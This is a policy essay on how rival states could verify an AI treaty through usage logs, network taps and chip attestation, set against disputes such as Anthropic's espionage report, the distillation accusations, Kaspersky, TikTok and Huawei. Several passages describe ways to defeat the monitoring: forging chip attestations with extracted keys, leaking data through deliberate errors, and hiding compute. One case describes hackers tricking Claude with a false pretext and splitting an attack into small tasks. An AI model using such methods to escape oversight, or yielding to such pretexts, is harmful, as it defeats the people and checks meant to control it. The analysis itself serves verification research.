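Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new hardware, so A and B could start with them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A large secret project would need many such people to stay silent. In Baker and colleagues' plan, A would regularly send relevant employees to an office guarded by B's inspectors. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that A could not tell who had reported something. The employees could also say whether the parts of A's declaration about their own work were true.

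This would work much better against the diversion of 800 chips than against the deletion of 100 log entries, which a few carefully chosen people could carry out. Its value may also decline as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Intelligence agencies would remain useful in either case. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and in the North Korean case American satellite photographs helped persuade its board.

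### Uses that leave no provider log

All these methods start from a known provider or data center. A could evade them by running a model somewhere else.

The easiest way to avoid both the provider's log and the taps is to run an open-weight model on private machines. Chip tracking would not help much if those machines were ordinary ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for enforcing AI agreements, leaves consumer graphics chips out of its scope. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that violations will need fewer chips as algorithms improve. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest capabilities and gain time to build defenses before those capabilities spread. In the example, the taps would therefore help enforce the ban only while hosted models were clearly better at planning attacks than anything A's intelligence service could run on its own machines.

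A could also build a hidden data center. Satellites might spot it, and suppliers of chips, cooling equipment or power might reveal it, but an underground or underwater building would be harder to find. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onward rather than search for buildings. To keep watch over a deployed model, they suggest strong security that stops its weights from leaving the monitored data center. That could work against thieves, but it would be much less convincing if A's government could order the provider to copy the weights, since a single server with a few chips can be enough to run a model. The designers of network taps do not claim to solve this problem, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) places undeclared computers "fully outside of the scope" of its design.

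Classified networks are the most awkward case because everyone knows they exist. Palantir's Maven, a military targeting system that reportedly ran Claude, helped select targets in the 2026 war on Iran. Dario Amodei said in June 2026 that he did not know whether Claude had played a role in a strike there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. His answer suggests that Anthropic had no log that could settle the question. The military may well have kept one, but B would have even less chance than Anthropic of seeing it.

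Nuclear safeguards are a discouraging precedent because the United States and China, as recognized nuclear-weapon states, choose which civilian facilities to open to the IAEA and keep their weapons programs outside its safeguards. An AI agreement between them could easily include the same exemption. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic about data centers but expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

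### Cost, intrusion and readiness

Critics can reasonably object that independent measurement would be expensive and intrusive, and that most of the equipment hasn't been built. The cost depends largely on whether existing chips can stay in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is a strong reason to add separate devices to the chips already installed. Cankaya thinks such equipment must cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 chips at the same price, that would be less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million. Meeting these targets would depend partly on how much irrelevant traffic the taps had to process.

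The objection to intrusion is harder to answer. A would let its main rival attach equipment to the cables that carry its companies' secrets and its officials' prompts. Supporters reply that only hashes and short verdicts would leave the building, and that A would check every one. B's machine in the sealed room could still leak data one bit at a time by deliberately returning wrong results, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya also recognizes that a sealed room in every data center would create many places where secrets could escape. Baker and colleagues would limit intrusion by inspecting only very large computing projects, but then B could not inspect the 100 requests.

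Researchers disagree most about how soon any of this could work, partly because they have different systems in mind.

| Proposal | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections and chip tracking, with secure hardware later | Inspections could begin at once; most other methods need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Six overlapping layers | Methods that rely on people could come first; a state could probably evade the technical ones until research advances |
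| Harack and colleagues | Special verification hardware in data centers and a jointly verified data center | Possible within a few years, with serious effort |
| Cankaya | Taps, hashes and sealed rooms, built from existing types of components | Aims for deployment in weeks or months, but important parts still need building and testing |

Cankaya's timetable looks optimistic. His draft does not yet settle how to install the taps securely or power them, and nobody has built the hardened device it needs to strip hidden signals from network traffic. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center, put cameras on the doors and interview the staff long before anyone had a tap that both governments would accept. These checks would give B a fair chance of noticing if 800 chips went missing, but would not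 reveal what anyone had typed.

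## Have states accepted records or safeguards offered by a rival's companies?

The proposals for custodians, cryptographic proofs and network taps all assume that a state would trust a rival's records more if the evidence were better. Skeptics reply that governments reject such evidence for political reasons, however good it is. The United States and China have never inspected each other's AI logs under an agreement, so the closest tests are public disputes over what an AI company's records or software revealed, and two cases in which a company offered safeguards to a government that distrusted the company's home state.

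### Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers

The best-known accusation drawn from an AI usage log came in November 2025, when Anthropic attributed an espionage campaign to the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days tracing it, closed the accounts, and notified the authorities and some of the targets. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

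Readers had to take Anthropic's word for nearly all of this, because the report contains no log entries and very little about how the company identified the group. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave more detail in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The usage logs showed people who mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped during a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China.

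These clues would help an investigator, but a rival state could dismiss several of them, so the log alone could not establish who was behind the accounts. Anyone who wanted to frame China could work Chinese office hours. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for Chinese state hackers to use a private model than an American one whose owner was likely to catch them, and she suggested that they wanted to be seen.

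The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). As far as is publicly known, China did not ask to see the logs and Anthropic did not offer them.

Some Western experts had a similar complaint. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organizations can look for on their own networks, and security researchers usually publish them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited the company for going public but wanted prompts, code samples and details of what had failed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist,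 suspected a commercial motive and told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack. Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators privately to companies and laboratories with which it had information-sharing agreements. This helped those organizations defend themselves but did not give China any evidence to examine.

Publishing the indicators would probably not have changed Beijing's answer. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) contrasts Anthropic's report with a recent advisory in which CISA and foreign agencies published detailed indicators of Chinese state espionage. China had rejected that kind of evidence too. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), Guo Jiakun responded to an August 2025 advisory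 on the hacking group Salt Typhoon by calling the United States the world's largest "hacking empire". He also repeated a Chinese institution's claim that Volt Typhoon, another group that Washington links to Beijing, was really a ransomware gang, but he did not dispute any specific indicator.

Third countries may be more willing than a rival to accept such evidence. Spain's intelligence center, one of the foreign agencies that joined the Salt Typhoon advisory, would have had less reason than China to reject a sound technical case.

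Anthropic's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a section of indicators for a Russian espionage group and names the group's malware. It also notes that Microsoft described the same method of theft in July 2026. Microsoft's findings are a real check on Anthropic's log, although Moscow could object that both companies are American.

### The dispute over copied models

The largest dispute over AI logs concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them from MiniMax.

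The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which need not look suspicious. Anthropic found the pattern by linking accounts with shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical prompts. It then traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared MiniMax's activity with that company's published product plans. Resellers made the tracing harder. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. An inspecting state that received such a log without payment details and network addresses would have had little chance of identifying who was behind the copying.

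Anthropic published totals, descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt, although it wrote that it was making "the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". None of the three developers had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

In April, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July, the US government accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's new Fable model to create Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026).

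This time an employee of an accused company, Moonshot's Randy Xian, answered with dates that could be checked. He said that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts also criticized the accusation as unsupported. China's commerce ministry cited the short interval between Chinese and American releases in a July 27 statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), which CSET translated.

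Xian's argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It is weaker if Moonshot used Fable only in the last stage of training, since Anthropic had seen MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Neither Anthropic nor the White House appears to have published a count, from Anthropic's logs, of the requests that suspected Moonshot accounts sent to Fable between July 1 and July 15. Such a count would have shown outsiders whether large-scale copying was possible.

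### The joint advisory of September 2026

On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a much more specific joint advisory. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models. It also described how the companies spread requests across accounts, cloud services and resellers to hide the requests' origin. The agencies appear to have published conclusions drawn from logs and other intelligence, but not the log entries themselves.

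The agencies wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this was an inference and that the advisory contained no direct evidence of state direction.

The dates in one of the claims appear inconsistent. According to SecureWorld's summary, DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of its V3 and R1 models and targeted GPT-5 and Grok 4, among others. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out in the summer of 2025, so copying them could have helped only later versions of the DeepSeek models. Beijing could have pointed this out using public release dates.

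China rejected a US intelligence advisory on distillation that named six Chinese AI firms. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to "stop leveling false allegations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). Her answer addressed none of the claims about individual companies, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Before the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

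China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller reply in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It argued that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, that distillation was common practice, and that American companies had distilled Chinese models on a large scale. It also called American providers' restrictions on customers' locations unfair and offered to discuss the matter in the two governments' AI dialogue.

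Better logs could address only the factual part of this reply. If the ministry thinks distillation is legitimate, a complete and authentic record of every query would prove only that Chinese companies had done something Beijing does not consider wrong. The two countries have not agreed on a rule against distillation. In the example of states A and B, both have already accepted a ban, so a dispute over a log would mainly be about whether someone had broken the ban.

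China's public position may also differ from what its officials believe. That same month, its internet regulator was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. The regulator would have had little reason to investigate if it was sure that neither company had been using Claude.

The agencies also suggested that American providers secretly give worse answers to accounts suspected of distillation. If a provider did this by altering a model's output, an inspector who reran the logged prompt on the stated model could get a different answer and suspect that the log was forged. A treaty would have to require providers to record such changes in the log, even if they hid them from the customer.

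### China's warning about Claude Code

In July 2026 a Chinese industry ministry platform in turn accused an American company, warning that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a "security backdoor" that sent out data on users' location and identity without their consent. *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code* (Asokan, 2026) says that a researcher known as Thereallo had reported the tracker days earlier and called it "prompt steganography", meaning that it hid information in the text of prompts.

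Anthropic admitted the tracker existed, called it an experiment to stop unauthorized resellers and distillation, and removed it. It also criticized the warning, because it has never offered Claude in China. Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused in June of trying to copy Claude, banned its employees from using Claude Code, effective July 10.

The two sides agreed on the central fact unusually quickly. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, so a researcher without access to Anthropic's systems could examine it. The two sides still disagreed about whether the tracker was spyware or a reasonable defense, and outsiders could not check how Anthropic had used the data it received.

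Such a tracker could help a provider identify the real user behind a reseller's account, which an inspecting state would want. But if the provider hides it, the rival government has good reason to suspect the tracker collects more than the provider admits. A and B would have to agree openly on what identifying data the software sends.

### China's accusations against the United States

Beijing has also asked others to accept evidence it did not share. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of using 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" against the center that keeps China's standard time. The Associated Press's *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) reports that the ministry said it had evidence but did not include it in its post. China's national computer emergency center separately published a technical analysis, but the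 analysis did not give foreign experts access to the affected systems.

The US embassy did not address the allegation and instead called Chinese cyberattacks the most persistent threat to American government and business. Mao Ning's reply to the distillation advisory was equally unresponsive, which suggests that avoiding the details of an accusation is ordinary diplomatic behavior and not peculiar to China.

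### Kaspersky's safeguards

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened itself to inspection much more than any of the AI companies did. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a customer's computer, and it often sends suspicious ones to its maker for analysis. In October 2017, American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret NSA files on the home computer of someone who worked for the agency.

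Kaspersky searched its own records and published an explanation. It said that in 2014 its software had detected malware on a computer and uploaded an archive that turned out to contain the NSA's hacking tools. According to the company, its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered staff to delete the archive. The company promised to let a trusted third party check the details, but its records could not prove that nobody had copied the archive before it was deleted. The US government had already told civilian agencies to remove the software, and Congress banned its federal use in December 2017.

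Kaspersky then began moving the processing of customers' suspicious files to Zurich, first for European customers in 2018 and later for those in the United States. It opened a center where governments and business customers could examine its source code, and hired outside auditors. When the US Commerce Department considered a wider ban, the company proposed that an independent reviewer check its data handling and software updates.

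The department banned the software in June 2024 anyway. It gave several reasons:

- Russia's government had jurisdiction over the company and could compel it to cooperate.
- Kaspersky's products gave it access to sensitive data on American computers.
- The company could use updates to install malicious software, or leave customers exposed by withholding them.
- Other companies built Kaspersky's software into their own products, so customers might not know they were using it.

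The US Commerce Department concluded that no safeguard short of a ban on Kaspersky's software would be enough. Kaspersky replied that the decision rested on geopolitics and theoretical concerns. The department did not publish proof that the company had sabotaged an American customer.

Storing files in Zurich did not remove the danger from updates. A hostile update could do damage within minutes, so an independent reviewer would have had to check every update before release without delaying protection against new viruses. A usage log is less dangerous because it is a passive record, and the inspecting state does not have to install the provider's software on its own machines. The department's reasoning therefore applies only partly to an AI log, though its first point, about the home state's power over the company, clearly applies.

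### TikTok, Oracle and the courts

TikTok's parent, ByteDance, offered Washington even more control. In August 2022, it submitted a draft agreement to the US government committee that reviews foreign investment. Under the draft, the American company Oracle would store American users' data and inspect TikTok's code. A separate subsidiary, with directors approved by the government, would handle the data. Outside monitors and auditors would check compliance, and the government could order the app to shut down if TikTok broke certain terms. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion carrying out parts of the plan.

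The government found the plan inadequate. It argued that some data on Americans would still go to China and that ByteDance would keep control of the algorithm that selects videos. Officials told the court that the source code had about 2 billion lines, that Oracle would need around three years to review it, and that TikTok's engineers kept changing it. They also doubted that they could detect violations or rely on ByteDance to comply in good faith.

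ByteDance had damaged its own case. In December 2022 it admitted that employees had used TikTok data to track journalists while trying to find the source of leaks. The admission showed that staff had misused data the company had promised to protect, though it did not prove that Beijing had obtained any.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. A federal appeals court upheld the law in December, deferring to the government's judgment that the draft agreement would not work. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025, citing the risk that China could obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users. It held that Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive remedy. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but neither court relied on it.

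President Trump then postponed enforcement for a year while his administration negotiated a sale. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the protection of American users' data and the app's algorithm in the United States. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Oracle still guards the data and reviews the software, so the settlement kept much of the technical plan Washington had rejected and added a change of ownership.

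### Inadequate evidence or other interests

| Dispute | Who held the records | What the public could see | The other side's answer | Offer of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers using Claude | Anthropic | A descriptive report | China objected to accusations without evidence | None known |
| Copied models | American AI companies; US agencies had their own intelligence | Totals, methods, and the names of companies and models | China denied any basis in fact or law | None known |
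| Claude Code | Anthropic held the collected data; users had the program | The program, which a researcher examined | Anthropic admitted the tracker and removed it | None known for the collected data |
| China's time center | Chinese authorities | An accusation and a technical analysis | The US embassy did not address it | None known |
| Kaspersky | Kaspersky | Audit results; governments and business customers could examine the code | Washington banned the software | Yes, including an independent reviewer |
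| TikTok | TikTok and Oracle | The main terms of the draft agreement | Washington demanded a sale | Yes, by Oracle and outside monitors |

The American refusals support the view that the evidence was inadequate. In both cases the government identified a specific weakness that the safeguards left open. For Kaspersky it was the risk of a hostile update, and for TikTok it was code that changed faster than anyone could review it. The Claude Code dispute also supports this view, because the accused company conceded the main fact once outsiders could examine the program.

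China's replies fit better with the view that it refused in order to protect other interests. Its officials gave much the same answer to a report without technical indicators as to an advisory full of them. Accepting either would have embarrassed Beijing, and accepting the distillation claims could have exposed Chinese companies to sanctions. A government in that position has little reason to ask for the logs, since they might prove the accusation.

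Other interests probably influenced Washington too. If TikTok's data practices were as dangerous as the government had told the Supreme Court, it is hard to explain on security grounds alone why the government went a year without enforcing the law. The app was popular, and its sale had become part of wider trade negotiations with China. Still, the original objection may have been sincere. The government's main complaint was that a company under Beijing's influence controlled the data and the code, and the settlement addressed this by changing the ownership.

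None of these disputes arose under an agreement that both states wanted, so they are weak evidence about how A and B would behave. China got no American records in exchange for accepting Anthropic's, and Washington could ban Kaspersky without losing access to anything in Russia. If B rejected A's log without good reason, A could stop accepting B's, and B would have to weigh that loss. Rules set in advance also help. Canada deeply distrusted Iran but accepted the Paris reading of Flight 752's recorders, which was done under existing aviation rules with Canadian investigators present.

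An agreement could also give companies a safer way to disclose evidence. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to withhold details from the public, because explaining exactly how it links accounts would help the next group avoid detection. Inspectors from both states could examine those details in private and publish only their findings.

The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing could lead to a fairer test of whether a state will accept records from a rival's companies. Suppose a criminal in China used a Chinese company's model to attack an American hospital, and Beijing reported the incident and offered the relevant log entries for joint examination. Washington would have to decide whether to believe the entries, knowing that if it rejected them, China might not cooperate after the next attack.

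## Whose chips and software would vouch for the log?

Beijing could make its log entries more credible by adding an attestation, a chip's signed statement about the program that wrote them. Washington would then depend on the company that made the chip and certified its signing key. If that company was Huawei, Washington would be relying on one company under Chinese law to confirm the records of another. Attestation protects an inspecting state from the home state only if the home state has less power over the chip maker than over the AI provider. Even then, the inspecting state must trust some chip, key or manufacturer without further proof, and engineers call whatever it trusts in this way the root of trust.

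### From a log entry to the maker's key

A server that runs a large model usually has an ordinary processor, typically from Intel or AMD, and several AI chips, most often from Nvidia. All three companies are American. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the chain of trust on AMD's server processors. A small security processor inside the main chip signs a report on the software the machine has loaded. It computes the signing key from a secret seed unique to that chip and from the version of the chip's firmware (its built-in software). AMD's online service supplies a certificate for the key, and that certificate leads back to AMD's root key.

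A home state could interfere at almost every link.

| Link | Who controls it | How the home state could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Program that writes the log | The provider | Have the provider install a version that differs from the code inspectors read |
| Chip's secret seed and signing key | The provider, which has the chip in its building | Have the provider extract the key and sign false reports |
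| Chip's firmware | The chip maker | Have the maker sign firmware that reports false hashes |
| Certificates for signing keys | The chip maker | Have the maker certify a key that belongs to no real chip |
| Root key | The chip maker | Obtain a copy and certify anything |
| Manufacture | A factory, often TSMC's in Taiwan | Have the factory alter the circuits, if the state has enough influence there |

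If A is the United States, the provider and all three chip makers are under American law. The chip makers could help forge the log, so China gains little from their extra signatures. If A is China and its provider uses Nvidia chips, the United States can believe the attestation more easily, but China has to run its officials' prompts on its main rival's hardware, and Nvidia could help the United States spy on them.

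There is no public case of a government forcing a chip company to forge an attestation. In the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on protected chips, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for their processors and that the US government could secretly demand it. The post calls this argument speculative, and the argument relies on national security letters, which can demand only basic customer records, not keys.

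The case of Lavabit, a small email company that Edward Snowden used, is a better precedent. In 2013 a federal court ordered it to hand over its private encryption key so that the government could monitor an account. The owner eventually complied and shut the company down. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling against him without deciding whether the government could lawfully demand the key. If a state obtained a chip maker's signing key through a similar order, it could forge attestations, even though the order only required disclosure.

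### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to meet American export limits. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. About two weeks later, on July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, according to Fortune (2025). The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

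The Chinese regulator offered indirect evidence that Nvidia's H20 chip posed backdoor risks. Its notice, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The regulator does not appear to have published any technical finding about the H20 since.

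Nvidia denied the charge, and in August it argued against such controls in general. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access. The National Security Agency introduced that chip in 1993, and researchers found fundamental flaws in it. Nvidia defended optional monitoring software that customers knew about and controlled, but called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The denial could do little to reassure Beijing, because the dispute was about whether to believe Nvidia.

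The notice was probably aimed at the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to catch smuggled chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill would require exporters to verify chips' locations through inspections, signed company statements or a signal from the chip itself. The American chip industry's association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible.

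By November Nvidia was planning its own location checks. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies a chip's location and identity. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The act is not yet law.

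None of this shows that the H20 had a backdoor. Customers install Fleet Intelligence openly, its code is open source, and its stated purpose is to locate and monitor chips, not to read prompts or shut anything down. But Nvidia had defended monitoring software as optional, and less than 16 months later, under heavy scrutiny in Washington, it required some foreign customers to use such software. A Chinese official deciding whether to accept Nvidia as a root of trust would probably give that change more weight than the denial.

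### Breaking into protected chips

A's provider might not need the chip maker's help to forge an attestation. Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers published three attacks that extracted secret keys, or the seed from which a chip computes them.

| Attack | Access needed | Reported cost and time | What it yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical access to a server with an older type of memory | Under $1,000 and under 45 minutes | An Intel signing key, which the researchers used to forge attestations |
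| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 and about 15 minutes | An Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine, and signing keys from a program on a protected AMD machine |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | Full control of the server's software and firmware, but no physical access | No special equipment; time not reported | The secret seed of an AMD Milan processor |

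Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for this kind of physical attack at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that hobbyists could build it from secondhand parts. The team also used an attestation from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation while running programs without any protection. One of the systems they broke came from Phala Network, which had measured how little protected execution slowed Nvidia's chips. In the example, A's provider could use such an attack to run an altered logging program while sending B a valid attestation for the approved one.

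Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like TEE.fail outside the scope of their chips' protections, and neither intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Intel told the researchers that an update could not repair the memory encryption in existing processors. The companies' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, who want protection against hackers and prying administrators and can rely on the cloud company's guards to keep strangers away from the servers. Under an agreement between A and B, however, those guards work for the party under inspection, which can spend far longer than 15 minutes alone with its own machines.

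AMD also saw no need to act on BadFuse, because the attack first exploits a flaw that the company had disclosed in 2021. But AMD had designed its key system to limit the damage from such old flaws. The chip hashes its seed repeatedly and gives newer firmware a value from earlier in the sequence. Firmware can therefore hash forward to the keys for older versions but cannot work backward to those for newer ones. An attacker who has the seed can compute every key and so forge a report for any firmware version. Shen and Qin, who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, demonstrated this only on the first generation of chips with this key system, so later ones may be safer.

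Since TEE.fail, some services have begun checking that a protected processor is in a secure location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research center, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The usual method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber, so an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond in the round trip leaves about 20 miles of uncertainty. B could use such a check to determine whether a chip was in Virginia or Shanghai, but not whether it was in the declared data center or a laboratory across town.

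### Britain's inspection of Huawei

An attestation from a trustworthy chip still gives B only a hash of the logging program, which B has to match to code its experts have read. Britain had trouble with this step for years. In 2010 Huawei opened and funded a center in Banbury where security-cleared British staff examined the source code of its telecoms equipment. From 2014 a board led by British security officials oversaw the center's work.

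People write a program as source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary that runs on the equipment. Compiling the same source twice can produce different binaries, because the compiler may insert the time or the names of folders on the engineer's computer. A company can prevent this by controlling every step, so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical binary. Huawei's process was too disorderly to ensure this. In 2019 the oversight board reported that the center could not be confident that the code it had examined was the code running on British networks.

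The inspectors found 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions, in the software of one Huawei product. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. This should worry an inspecting state, because ordinary carelessness was enough to defeat the check despite Huawei's funding and years of access.

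In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer manage the risk from whatever components replaced those chips. In July the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

American cloud companies have a similar gap. Google publishes the firmware binary for its protected virtual machines but not the source code, according to the Ritual employee's post, so outsiders cannot rebuild the binary and compare. Since 2013, the developers of the Tor privacy browser have released software that always compiles to the same binary. A and B could avoid the gap by requiring a small logging program built the same way, though checking the chip it runs on is much harder.

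### Ways to depend less on one chip maker

Baker and colleagues propose that engineers publish and thoroughly vet open designs for the security functions of AI chips. Experts in both states could then look for flaws before production. But chip makers would need years to adopt such designs, and a factory could still produce chips that differ from them.

Inspectors could test for that by picking delivered chips at random, cutting them open, and comparing scans of the circuits with the design. If A has 10,000 chips and 100 are rigged, destroying 300 at random would give B about a 95% chance of finding at least one rigged chip. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost $9 million. If only 10 were rigged, B would have to destroy about 2,600 chips, worth $78 million, for the same chance. If only one were rigged, B would have to destroy 9,500. Random destruction therefore works well against a backdoor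 in every chip from a factory but poorly against a few rigged chips, and a single rigged chip would be enough for the 100 forbidden requests.

The scans might also miss some changes to a chip. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who changed a circuit's behavior without adding components or changing the layout, by altering the traces of other elements added to its silicon. Another team showed in 2014 that an electron microscope could reveal such changes, but checking all 80 billion transistors of an Nvidia H100 would be an enormous job. Baker and colleagues list how to compare a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved research problem.

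In Cankaya's sealed room, where both sides' computers must agree before any result leaves, each state could use devices from its own manufacturers. Forging a result would then require rival manufacturers to cooperate. According to the Ritual employee's post, one honest machine is enough to expose a false result, but each additional machine that holds a secret is another place it could leak from.

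Different chips round numbers differently, so getting identical results from them may be difficult. Verde, a system that Cankaya cites, did this on several Nvidia chips by controlling the order of operations, but that does not show that an American and a Chinese chip would produce the same results. Cankaya also cites SAFER PATH, which relies on physically different processors to defeat hidden circuits, but its prototype used 30 identical processors on a single chip.

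Cankaya also describes a way to use a powerful chip without trusting it. Suppose Chinese inspectors want to rerun a logged request on an Nvidia chip. A simple Chinese-made device sends the prompt and settings to the chip, withholds the output recorded in the log, and then compares the chip's output with it. A compromised chip cannot fake a match because it never receives the recorded output. This works less well for deciding whether a prompt concerned a power grid, since the log contains no independently established answer. Inspectors could repeat the power-grid check on chips from different makers.

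Network taps reduce the problem further, because they are far simpler than AI chips and each state would have to trust only its own taps. If both states guarded a trusted cluster together, neither would be alone with the machines, which is the main protection against attacks like TEE.fail. But this would not protect the thousands of servers where the provider writes the log, so B would still need taps or inspectors there.

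### Could both sides ever trust the same chip?

Cankaya thinks it is close to impossible to build a processor that two rival states would both trust, and he urges researchers to give such projects much lower priority. He writes that nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Even if a state fixes every flaw its rival reports, it cannot know whether the rival is keeping another one secret.

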